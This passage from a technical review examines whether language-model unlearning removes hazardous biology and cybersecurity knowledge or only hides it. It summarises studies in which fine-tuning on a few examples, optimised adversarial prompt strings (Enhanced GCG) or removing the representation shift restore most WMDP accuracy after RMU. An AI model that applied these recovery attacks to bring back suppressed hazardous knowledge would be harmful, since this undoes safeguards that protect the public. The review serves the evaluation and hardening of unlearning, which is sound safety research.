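The number v_q is the stored answer to question q, and g is a gate that all the questions share. With g = 1, the model answers everything correctly. With g = 0, z is 0 for every question. HSIC between z and the answers is then zero, and no probe on z can do better than guessing, even though all the answers are still in the weights.

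If an attacker fine-tunes the gate on ten of the facts, again with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, g rises to 0.1 after one step and about 0.65 after ten. After the first step, the sign of z is correct for all 100 questions, including the 90 the attacker never supplied.

Suppose the developer had instead erased the table by setting every v_q to 0 and left the gate open. Before fine-tuning, z is again 0 for every question, so no test on z can distinguish this model from the one with the closed gate. Fine-tuning on ten facts fills in ten entries. The other 90 stay at 0, so the model can only guess on those questions and gets about 45 right.

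An optimiser that started from the working model and minimised only a penalty on z would mostly close the gate, because the gate affects all 100 questions while each entry affects only one. Gradient descent in small steps lowers g² and the sum of all the v_q² by equal amounts, because z depends only on the products of g and each v_q. Since g² starts at 1 and the sum at 100, the sum is still 99 when the gate has closed, and each stored answer is about 99.5% of its original size.

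Real networks don't have one gate for all their hazardous facts, and real training includes other loss terms. But the example shows that a penalty can reach zero while premise 3 is still false.

### Gates and tables in language models

In each feed-forward layer of a language model, one set of weights computes coefficients from the input and another holds value vectors. The layer's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Researchers often treat the value vectors as a store of facts, so they are the closest equivalent to the table, and the coefficients act as gates.

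Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used this division to find out what unlearning changes. They used two common fine-tuning methods to make two 7-billion-parameter models unlearn ten well-known concepts each. They then restored parts of the original model and measured how far its predictions returned, with 1 meaning full recovery. Restoring the value vectors gave a score below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring both coefficients and attention across more layers gave over 0.9.

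The low score for restoring the value vectors proves little by itself, because even if unlearning had erased them, restoring them would have no effect while the coefficients suppressed them. The high score for restoring the coefficients is better evidence, because the original coefficients could hardly restore the predictions unless the unlearned model's value vectors were largely intact. However, these coefficients came from the model before unlearning. The experiment therefore shows that the value vectors survived, but not that an attacker without the original model could easily find the right coefficients.

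Fine-tuning experiments suggest that an attacker can often recover knowledge that a model seems to have lost. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, and that a few more training steps on a relevant task can bring those abilities back. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), fine-tuning on general instructions raised an unlearned model's score on forgotten news from 40.2 to 58.1, although the instructions were unlikely to contain the news. An attacker may not even need fine-tuning, since *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasising keywords in the prompt could revive forgotten knowledge.

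Lee and colleagues tested whether models that behave identically also store the same knowledge. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost the same. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had learned to imitate the English-only model had no such advantage. All three models had produced nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from the weights. The experiment matched outputs instead of penalising representations, but there is no obvious reason to expect an HSIC penalty on a hidden layer to remove what the weights below that layer store.

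Some methods leave the stored knowledge in place. *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) keeps an image classifier's original weights and adds a small learned function after its second-to-last layer. The function makes forgotten images look like average ones, but anyone who has the weights can delete it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, calls methods that only suppress knowledge a pragmatic alternative, because true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters.

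### Fine-tuning an encoder after the penalty ends

The nuisance model predicts that fine-tuning will bring back any factor that the input still contains. One could test this by training an encoder with an MMD or HSIC penalty, switching the penalty off, fine-tuning the encoder to predict the hidden factor, and comparing it with a network trained from scratch. No such experiment appears to have been published for either penalty.

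The closest experiment is by Song and Shmatikov, who used adversarial training. They trained a five-layer network to identify the gender of a face while trying to hide which of 500 people the face belonged to. They applied the adversarial penalty to one layer at a time, then fine-tuned the network to identify people. The table gives results for the weakest penalty they tried in this experiment.

| Penalised layer | Change in gender accuracy | Identity accuracy compared with training from scratch, reusing the penalised layer | The same, reusing the third layer |
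|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.7 points | −6.4 points | −1.7 points |
| Third | −0.6 points | +0.7 points | +0.7 points |
| Fifth | +0.1 points | +4.5 points | +7.4 points |

Penalising the last layer did not reduce gender accuracy but gave little protection. The fine-tuned network still identified people better than one trained from scratch, especially when it reused an earlier layer. Penalising the first layer removed this advantage and lowered gender accuracy slightly, but the strongest penalty there lowered it by 45 points, to about the level of guessing.

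A kernel penalty might do better at the layer where it applies, but earlier layers could still retain the information. Penalising all of those layers too could remove low-level features that the main task needs.

Work on social bias in language models provides weaker evidence. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) fine-tuned two debiased models on ordinary tasks for 5,500 steps, and their measured bias rose on every task. Bias also rose in models that had never been debiased, so the debiased models may have learned new bias from the fine-tuning data rather than recovered the old. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024) recommends debiasing during fine-tuning even when the starting model has already been debiased, which amounts to keeping the penalty on. A developer can do this when fine-tuning their own model, but can't make someone else who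 has the weights do the same.

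## How to tell recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

In the nuisance model, ten steps of fine-tuning brought back a factor that the weights had completely lost. So when an unlearned language model starts answering correctly after fine-tuning, the knowledge may have survived unlearning, or the fine-tuning may have taught it. Probes have a similar problem, because they are trained on labelled examples and may learn answers from them that the representation doesn't contain.

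### How a test can supply the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on facts it could not have known. The model, Phi-1.5, was released before TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on TOFU, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, which they attribute to accidental regularities in the benchmark. There are ten questions per invented author, so if the training and test questions shared authors, the model may also have learned about those authors from the training questions. In either case, a similar gain in an unlearned model would not show that it had kept any of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

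A prompt can carry information too. Enhanced GCG is an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens which, placed before a question, makes an unlearned model more likely to answer correctly. In earlier work, a string optimised on fewer than ten questions raised accuracy on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits of information, and choosing one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15. Feng and colleagues therefore compared:

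- information in the recovered answers: 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits
- capacity of the string: 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

The string could in principle contain all the recovered answers. It would need to hold only 40% of the answers, or 1,040 bits, because a model that knew those and guessed the rest would also score 55%. But capacity is an upper limit, so this estimate shows only that injection is possible. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no obvious source for the other answers.

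Their experiment is more direct. They trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model. Placing the string before questions to the original model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string injected knowledge, but the original model already knew some biology, and the string may just have made it better at multiple-choice questions. Repeating the experiment with a model that had memorised wrong answers would help separate these explanations.

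### Testing on facts that the fine-tuning doesn't reveal

The most direct control is to fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on other, unrelated ones, as Deeb and Roger did. They divided each question set into five parts of 157 questions and kept one part for testing. They first had to filter WMDP, because some of its questions rely on the same facts and others test a skill.

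In a check of this design on randomly generated birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 25% for guessing. The usual procedure tries six learning rates and keeps the best result over six passes through the data, so part of the excess could be luck. A control therefore needs the same search over settings as the unlearned model, as well as the same number of training steps.

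The control also changes how to read their main measure, the recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning / original model's accuracy after fine-tuning

If the original model scores 90%, a model that never saw the birthdays and scores 31.2% has a recovery rate of 35%. Even complete removal would therefore give a recovery rate well above zero.

A test should also detect knowledge that is known to be present. To create such a case, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so unlearning did not change the layers trained on the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

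An even simpler choice is to fine-tune on text with no relevant content. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had unlearned Harry Potter on "Lorem ipsum" filler, and this restored about as much as fine-tuning on descriptions of the character did. The filler can't have taught the models about Harry Potter. But the paper measures recovery by word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of the gain may come from the models writing normal sentences again.

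### Comparing with a model that never knew

When the fine-tuning data may give away some answers, a researcher can fine-tune a second model that never saw the forget set, using the same data and training budget. The fine-tuning should teach both models the same things, so if the unlearned model learns the answers faster, that is evidence that some knowledge survived. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) applies a similar idea to the measures used to judge unlearning. It tests whether, according to a given measure, knowledge returns faster in an unlearned model than in a model trained only on the retain set. If it does, the measure had overstated how complete the unlearning was.

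An untrained network is a weaker control because it also lacks the knowledge the unlearned model was meant to keep. Luo and colleagues used an untrained network as the control in their grammar experiment. The fine-tuned model had an advantage over it from the kept rules, as well as from any deleted rules that survived. A control network trained only on the kept rules would have distinguished these two effects.

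For hazardous knowledge, the ideal control would be a large model trained without that material, but training one is usually too expensive. Researchers therefore often fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them, which makes a control easy to obtain. However, Deeb and Roger found that two of the three methods they tested removed invented birthdays taught this way much more successfully than knowledge from the original training. They warn that such experiments can make a method look more robust than it is.

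Comparing models at a single point in fine-tuning can also mislead. BLUR, a benchmark for relearning, found that fine-tuning on text about the forgotten topic restores more knowledge than fine-tuning on unrelated text. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR made one pass through each text collection, so larger collections got more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training. When they gave every collection the same number of steps, tested after each step and took the best score, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. The best score is a sensible estimate of what an attacker could achieve, but chance fluctuations can inflate it, so it should be compared with the control's best score.

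### Is a correct answer really knowledge?

Accuracy can rise because a model has become better at answering questions in general. A small study posted on an online forum fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, which contain no virology. One version, made by gradient difference, improved from 26% to 54% on WMDP's biology questions, but also from 25% to 55% on a general-knowledge test. The fine-tuning therefore probably restored the model's general ability to answer questions, rather than its biology knowledge in particular.

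The answer format also affects the results. Feng and colleagues found that an Enhanced GCG string brought accuracy on the biology questions to 53.9% when they took the model's most probable letter as its answer. Accuracy was only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer itself. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data.

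The forum study looked at written answers in more detail. Its author measured the average shift that unlearning had caused in each model's representations of the forget set, and removed that direction. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 28% to 54% for a model unlearned with RMU, and from 34% to 58% for one unlearned with a variant called ILU-RMU. The author then had both models write responses to questions whose answers had changed, and sorted the responses by whether the reasoning supported the correct option. For comparison, he or she did the same with questions that the models had answered correctly throughout.

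| Answers examined | Reasoning supports the answer | Text gives no support | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The author describes the samples as small, and the percentages are consistent with 30 answers per row. At that size, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points.

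The comparison rows show that contradictory reasoning was almost as common in answers that had been correct all along. The rate was only about 7% in the original Llama model, so most of the contradictions probably come from damage done by unlearning. Some lucky guesses are also expected. A model that knew 39% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 54%, and about 29% of its correct answers would be luck. The study gives good reason to think accuracy overstates recovery, but it doesn't show that more than half of the recovery was false.

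### Controls for probes, and the Open-MMUnlearning protocol

A probe that predicts a forgotten answer may be using clues other than the model's knowledge, such as one answer being more common than the rest. Training an identical probe on shuffled labels shows how accurate it can be with such clues alone. Another control, which Luo and colleagues used with grammar rules, is to train the probe only on facts the model should keep, then test it on forgotten ones. The training labels then contain no forgotten answers for the probe to learn.

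Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, published in October, combine several controls in a protocol for models that process both images and text. Their probes are linear, and the people or things in the test questions don't appear in the probe's training data. They compare the results with probes trained on random labels and with probes on a model that never saw the forget set. The relearning test works as follows:

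1. Divide the material about the forgotten targets into one part for fine-tuning and another for testing, with no questions in common.
2. Fix a budget, including the number of examples and training steps, the learning rate and which weights can change.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model and measure its gain on the test questions, along with any change on unrelated questions.
4. Give the model that never saw the forget set the same fine-tuning, and compare the two models' recovery at different budgets.

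Systematically faster recovery in the unlearned model is evidence that it kept some of the information, but Chen and colleagues state that high final accuracy after unlimited retraining is not.

Chen and colleagues' two tests did not distinguish a model that was taught the target facts and never made to forget them from one that was never taught them. The first test scored forgetting after relearning from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model got nothing right. The taught model scored 0.759 and the untaught one 0.760. In the second test, probes at two layers gave the taught model 0.993 and 0.996, and the untaught one 0.984 and 0.993. Scores for unlearned models are therefore weak evidence of whether the facts survived, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for the probes. The tests probably failed because the taught model had hardly learned the facts. It got 38.8% of the multiple-choice questions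 about them right, compared with 36.7% for the untaught model.

They also tested whether common measures could distinguish 15 models trained with the correct facts from 15 trained without them. Multiple-choice accuracy ranked the model trained with the facts higher in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. BLEU, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, did so in 91% of pairs.

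### HSIC as an audit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, use HSIC to check whether an image classifier has forgotten particular training photographs. They randomly split these photographs into two halves, pair each photograph in one half with one in the other, and compute HSIC between the paired representations. They repeat this 200 times with new pairings. They do the same for photographs known to be in the training data and for photographs known not to be. The unlearning passes if the forgotten photographs' HSIC values are distributed more like those of the unseen photographs than those of the training photographs.

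This differs from the permutation test for HSIC, whose null hypothesis is independence, because there is no true pairing to compare with the shuffled ones. With m pairs, the average of HSIC over all possible pairings is:

(1 − average similarity within the first half) × (1 − average similarity within the second half) / (m − 1)

This depends on how spread out the representations are within each half, not on any link between the halves. The audit may still work, because training can change how spread out the representations of the training photographs are. But a low value doesn't mean independence in the sense of premise 1.

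The audit's one hypothesis test compares the two reference sets. Its null hypothesis is that HSIC is no larger for training photographs than for unseen ones. The final decision about the forgotten photographs depends only on which reference set they are closer to, so it has no fixed false-alarm rate.

The audit often works well in practice. Zhang and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 network without a tenth of its training photographs, and the audit classified 94% of random samples of the missing photographs as unseen. For a network unlearned with the Unroll method, the figure was 4%. A standard attack for detecting training data gave nearly the same result for both networks.

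A pass shows that the forgotten photographs resemble unseen ones on this statistic. A method that fine-tunes on random labels passed for 83% of samples, but its network still classified 98.6% of the forgotten photographs correctly, compared with 93.3% for the retrained network. The forgotten photographs were chosen at random from ten ordinary classes. Unlearning can remove the influence of a particular cat photograph and leave the network able to recognise cats, so a pass would be poor evidence that a language model had lost a body of knowledge.

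### When a test finds nothing

Failing to recover knowledge with one test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In the forum study, removing the direction linked to refusing requests had no detectable effect on the ILU-RMU model, and the author could rule out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. But fine-tuning the same model on mathematics raised its biology score by 24 points.

A fine-tuning test can fail to recover forgotten knowledge even when its training data contains the answer. Yoon and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget the names of ten invented authors. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on other questions about those authors, such as where they were born, did not bring the names back, even though the questions included them. Fine-tuning on name questions about different authors brought some of the forgotten names back after a few updates, apparently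 because the sentences had the same form.

Fine-tuning on some facts may also fail to recover others if each fact is hidden in a different way. In the gate example, all the answers came back together because they shared a gate. Deeb and Roger expect that their test could fail if a different part of the model suppressed each fact.

Statistical audits have the same limit. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) presents its hypothesis test as a way to falsify claims of unlearning, and finds that several common methods unlearn poorly. Other tests compare a model's outputs with those of a model that never saw a given record. Google Research notes that these tests lose statistical power as models grow, and then need very large samples. An audit of a large model with few samples could therefore easily miss a real difference.

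| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on some facts, test on unrelated ones | Knowledge survived, if a model that never had it stays near guessing | Removal, if nothing comes back |
| Recovery curves for unlearned and never-taught models | The unlearned model has a head start | Removal, if the curves match |
| Probe with shuffled labels and a never-taught model as controls | The representation contains the information | That the weights don't store it, if the probe fails |
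| Optimised prompt | An attacker can get the answers | That they came from the model and not the prompt |
| Split-half HSIC | Forgotten examples resemble seen or unseen ones on one statistic | Independence, or loss of the underlying knowledge |

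## What probes and fine-tuning recover after standard unlearning

Most work on unlearning hazardous knowledge uses WMDP as the test and RMU as the baseline. As recently as November, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used RMU as the only baseline for two of its models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat. Probes recover very little from a model treated with RMU, but fine-tuning on a few examples restores nearly all of its WMDP score.

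### What WMDP measures

The version of WMDP that most later papers use has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. To write the benchmark, academics and technical consultants first set out the stages of an attack, then asked what an attacker would need to know at each one. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce.

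Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. But in interpreting low scores, they assume that a model that answers badly lacks the knowledge, and recovery experiments test that assumption.

WMDP also supplies text for unlearning. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the biology forget set includes the papers from which the questions came. The biology retain set consists of general biology papers, filtered by keyword to exclude the questions' topics. Fine-tuning on the forget set could therefore teach a model some of the answers, while fine-tuning on the retain set should teach it very few.

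### How RMU works

RMU changes how a model represents hazardous text at one layer, usually the seventh of 32 in a 7-billion-parameter model. It minimises:

loss = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

- h(x) is the model's representation of text x at the chosen layer, averaged over the tokens.
- h₀(x) is the representation of the same text in a frozen copy of the original model.
- u is a random vector of length 1, drawn once before training.
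- c sets how long the target vector is, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

The first term is zero when every hazardous text produces the same vector, c·u. The second is zero when harmless text produces the same representations as it did before unlearning. If the first term reached zero, no probe at that layer could distinguish between hazardous texts, and the HSIC between the representation and the content of those texts would also be zero.

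The optimiser can change only one weight matrix in each of layers five, six and seven, the one that holds the feed-forward layer's value vectors. In Zephyr-7B, these three matrices make up about 2.4% of the model's weights.

The retain set in this loss is usually Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rather than WMDP's general biology papers. RMU therefore directly protects the model's representations of encyclopedia text, but it protects those of ordinary biology only as far as this effect generalises.

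*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) explains why the model then answers badly. The later layers receive nearly the same vector, c·u, whatever the question was, and only small errors around it distinguish one question from another. The model therefore produces wrong or meaningless text with low confidence. The same effect blocks attacks that search for a prompt by following gradients. Changing the prompt barely changes the displaced vector, so the gradient is too close to zero to guide the search. This would happen whether or not the later layers still held the answers, so a failed search is weak evidence of removal.

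They also found that RMU works less well at middle and late layers. Representations in those layers are longer, and the forget loss fails to converge when their length exceeds c. They fix this by setting c in proportion to the length of each representation.

Keeping the target direction fixed matters much more than which direction is chosen. When Dang, Nguyen and colleagues replaced RMU's random vector with a direction associated with truthful answers, Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score fell to 24.9%, versus 26.5% with the random vector and 54.4% for the original model. In a closely related method, drawing a new random vector at every training step left the score at 53.1%, because successive updates pushed the representation in different directions and undid each other. The forget loss only requires the representation to move, and contains no information about which facts are hazardous or where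 the model stores them.

The published version of Zephyr-7B with RMU answers 29.9% of the biology questions correctly, down from 64.4%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, is 57.1%, down from 58.1%.

### Lowering the probability of the forget set

The other common approach works on the model's outputs. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, changing the weights so that the forget set becomes less probable. Its loss is the log-probability of the text, which can fall forever, so training keeps damaging the model long after it has stopped producing the text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. If r is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original, the loss is:

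(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

The slope of this loss with respect to the log-probability is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the slope is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. With the usual β of 0.1, the slope is 0.013 once the log-probability has fallen by 50. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, applied gradient ascent and NPO to Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its perplexity on unrelated text rose from 191 to 10,199 with gradient ascent and to 491 with NPO. Developers usually add a loss on the retain set to limit such damage. Gradient ascent with this addition is called gradient difference.

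### How much of the forget set a probe can still recognise

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) measures what five unlearning methods left in the representations of three models. The models had learned about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark and then unlearned some of them. The audit tests how well a probe can detect whether a question belongs to the forget set.

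It trains two linear probes, one on the original model's final layer and one on the unlearned model's, and requires them to make the same predictions. Residual knowledge is the reduction in uncertainty that the two probes achieve together, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no label.

| Method | Llama, 8B | Gemma, 9B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
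| NPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The retrained models are the right control, and their residual knowledge is almost zero, so the wording of the questions can't explain the higher figures for the other methods. But the audit measures whether a representation reveals that a question was in the forget set, not whether it contains the answer. The probe could be detecting a change that unlearning itself made to the representations of those questions. A high figure therefore shows that the model differs from one that never saw the data, but doesn't show that the model still contains the facts.

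The numbers are also less precise than they look. By the audit's definitions, residual knowledge and "unlearned knowledge", the part that only the original model has, should add up to the information in the original model. That total can't depend on the unlearning method, but for Llama it is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU. At least one of these sums must be wrong by 0.13 bits or more, which is more than RMU's entire residual. The ranking of the methods is more convincing because it is the same for all three models.

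Goel and colleagues found that residual knowledge correlated with how well fine-tuning reversed the unlearning, with coefficients between 0.60 and 0.71. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar relationship using geometric measures, such as how consistently questions about one subject, like Harry Potter, shift a model's representation in the same direction. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scattered shifts were harder to restore by putting examples in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.51. Other geometric measures were better predictors for other attacks, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. These measurements can help flag suspicious models, but they are too loosely related to recovery to certify that a model is safe.

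### A linear map that undoes unlearning

In *One-Point Contraction*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning in image classifiers destroys features or only rearranges them. They took the representations just before the final classifying layer and fitted a linear map from the unlearned network's to the original network's, using images outside the forget set. Applying this map to the forgotten images restored accuracy on them to within 5–15% of the original across 14 unlearning methods.

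The map never saw a forgotten image, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The result is good evidence that the unlearned networks still distinguish the images they were supposed to forget. As in the experiments of Yong and colleagues, though, the recovery counts as surviving knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the recovery from a network retrained without those images.

The paper's own method, One-Point Contraction, pulls the representations of all forgotten images towards a single point, and it withstood the test. This is expected, because no map can separate images that share the same representation. For the same reason, the test can't show what earlier layers contain.

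### A perfect probe and a one-step recovery

Rupa and Andy studied memorised text in a network of about 810,000 weights, small enough to control completely. They trained it to complete an opening phrase with a secret, then applied five published unlearning methods. Four of them, including NPO and RMU, lowered the secret's probability from 1 to about 0.0001 or less, but gradient ascent did not lower it. After every method, a probe still separated the memorised text from control text with 100% accuracy.

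With a single secret, however, the probe only has to recognise one text, so a perfect score is nearly guaranteed. A second experiment used nine memorised phrases and tested the probe on phrases it had not seen in training. It also added a proper control, a network that saw the same phrases with different endings each time, so it had nothing to memorise. Rupa and Andy trained the network that knew the secrets to imitate this control. The probability it gave the secrets fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, but the probe was still 92% accurate, compared with at most 66% on the control network.

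This is strong evidence that imitation left something behind, and it agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding for Korean. But the probe only separates memorised phrases from other phrases and doesn't recover the secrets themselves, so the network may have kept only information about which phrases it had once memorised.

They also edited the single attention head most responsible for recalling the secret. The secret's probability fell to 0.00013, but the probe remained at 100%. Part of the edit minimised an MMD penalty, though they credit the result to another part, which directly lowered recall.

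In a separate relearning test, one gradient step on the secret undid an edit to the network's value weights, bringing the secret's probability back above 0.9. The gradient step itself supplied the secret, so its quick return doesn't establish Rupa and Andy's conclusion that it was not removed. They report no such test on a network that had never learned the secret, and the unedited network took two steps by the same count, so the number of steps is hard to interpret.

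A second relearning test avoided this problem by fine-tuning on background text that didn't contain the secret. After 50 steps, the secret's probability was still below 0.003 in the edited network and below 0.016 in a randomly initialised one. This test showed no sign of hidden knowledge, though it may have failed to recover knowledge that was there. The one-step recovery could be new learning.

The paper's own unlearning method penalises the difference between memorised and control text along the direction that a linear probe uses. After Pythia-70M was trained this way, a new probe fitted to the deepest layer classified every held-out text incorrectly. Swapping that probe's two answers would raise its accuracy from 0% to 100%, so an audit should treat accuracy far below chance as leakage rather than erasure.

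### What a few examples of fine-tuning restored

In 2024, two groups independently tested whether RMU had removed hazardous knowledge or only hidden it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) compared RMU and NPO with DPO, which here trained the model to refuse hazardous questions. All three methods were applied to Zephyr-7B, which gets 64.4% of the biology questions right before unlearning. The researchers took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so that they would also count knowledge a refusal might hide.

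| Accuracy on WMDP biology questions | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answers read directly from the best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After removing the shift that treatment caused | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

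The test in the second row works like a probe, except that it uses the model's own output step to turn each layer's representation into an answer. RMU removed the most knowledge by this measure, but the RMU model also recovered the most in the three rows below. Both results fit the design of RMU, which, like CUT, displaces a representation and leaves most of the weights unchanged.

Ten examples are unlikely to have taught the model the answers. RMU's score rose by 31.7 points, or about 400 questions, and the retain set was keyword-filtered to exclude the topics of those questions, though such a filter can miss some material. The model's score on MMLU moved by less than two points, so it hadn't merely recovered a general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Łucki and colleagues call these examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, but they come from the same broad field, so "related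 but not containing the answers" would be more accurate.

The last row is even better evidence because it involves no training. As in the forum study, Łucki and colleagues removed the average shift that RMU had caused. Removing a direction can't add 400 answers, so the answers must have been in the weights all along. Setting the 0.9% of weights most responsible for the unlearning to zero can't teach a model biology either, yet it raised accuracy to 54.0%.

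Premise 3 is therefore false for RMU, because the model still stored nearly all of its original hazardous knowledge even though probes could recover almost none of it from the representations at any layer.

The evidence about NPO is less clear. Its score recovered to between 45% and 53% in these tests, so at least part of the knowledge survived. The rest may be gone or harder to reach. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples restored the original score for all three methods, but those examples contain enough biology text to teach the model some of the answers.

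### Recovery of facts that nobody supplied

Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after unlearning with each of RMU, gradient difference and RIA, which trains the model to give random incorrect answers. The fine-tuning facts gave no clue to the test facts, so this recovery is hard to explain unless the methods had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays shows that such a test doesn't always recover what a model once knew. Recovery was below 35% for gradient difference and RIA, which is about what complete removal would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easy to erase because fine-tuning had stored them only superficially. Even so, recovery was still high for RMU.

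They also varied the text used for unlearning. RMU did better than gradient difference when this text was related to the test facts but didn't necessarily contain them. Gradient difference did best when unlearning, fine-tuning and testing all used multiple-choice questions. RMU's forgetting apparently spreads more widely across a topic. This would be useful if the knowledge were gone, but a single displacement that hides many facts at once, like the shared gate in the toy model, could also produce the same pattern.

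### Cybersecurity text that restored biology

Recent experiments by Dang, Nguyen and colleagues support the idea of a shared gate. They used a variant of RMU that adds a fixed vector to the original representation of hazardous text instead of replacing the representation. Subtracting the vector would recover the original exactly, so even if training worked perfectly, the variant would hide the representation's content without destroying it.

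Zephyr-7B was made to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity together, using either a random vector or one associated with truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 63.9%.

| Vector added | After unlearning | After 5 biology forget-set examples | After 5 cybersecurity forget-set examples | After removing the shift |
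|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 34.3% | 62.8% |
| Sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 63.8% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

With the random vector, five biology examples restored about 410 correct answers. These examples came from the forget set, so they may have contained a few of the answers, but at roughly 5,000 tokens they can't have contained most of them. The cybersecurity examples are a much better control because they came from software repositories, and they restored biology almost as well as the biology examples. Software documentation doesn't teach virology, and a general recovery can't account for a gain of 31 points when the model's MMLU score had fallen by only 2.5, so the biology knowledge must have survived.

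Recovery was weaker in the other direction. Five biology examples raised the cybersecurity score from 25.3% to 33.6%, slightly less than halfway back to the original 43.3%. Cybersecurity examples raised it to 42.3%.

A small fine-tuning test can miss surviving knowledge, as it did with the other three vectors. With the truthfulness vector, fine-tuning on five biology examples left the score at 25.3%, about the level of guessing, but removing the shift brought it to 62.8%. Fine-tuning on larger samples from either the forget set or the general biology papers also restored the knowledge.

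Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the hazardous knowledge, probably because the same collection had served as the retain set during unlearning. Unlearning had already kept the representations of such text in place, so further training on it did not require moving the representations of hazardous text back. General biology papers were not in the retain set. Unlearning had probably displaced their representations along with those of hazardous text, so predicting the papers well again meant reversing that shift.

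In other cases, fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore the knowledge, as school mathematics did in the forum study and meaningless filler did in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. So when fine-tuning on a particular text restores nothing, the reason may be how that text was treated during unlearning. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues don't interpret the Wikipedia result as a sign that the knowledge was removed, and they acknowledge that their methods may only mask it.

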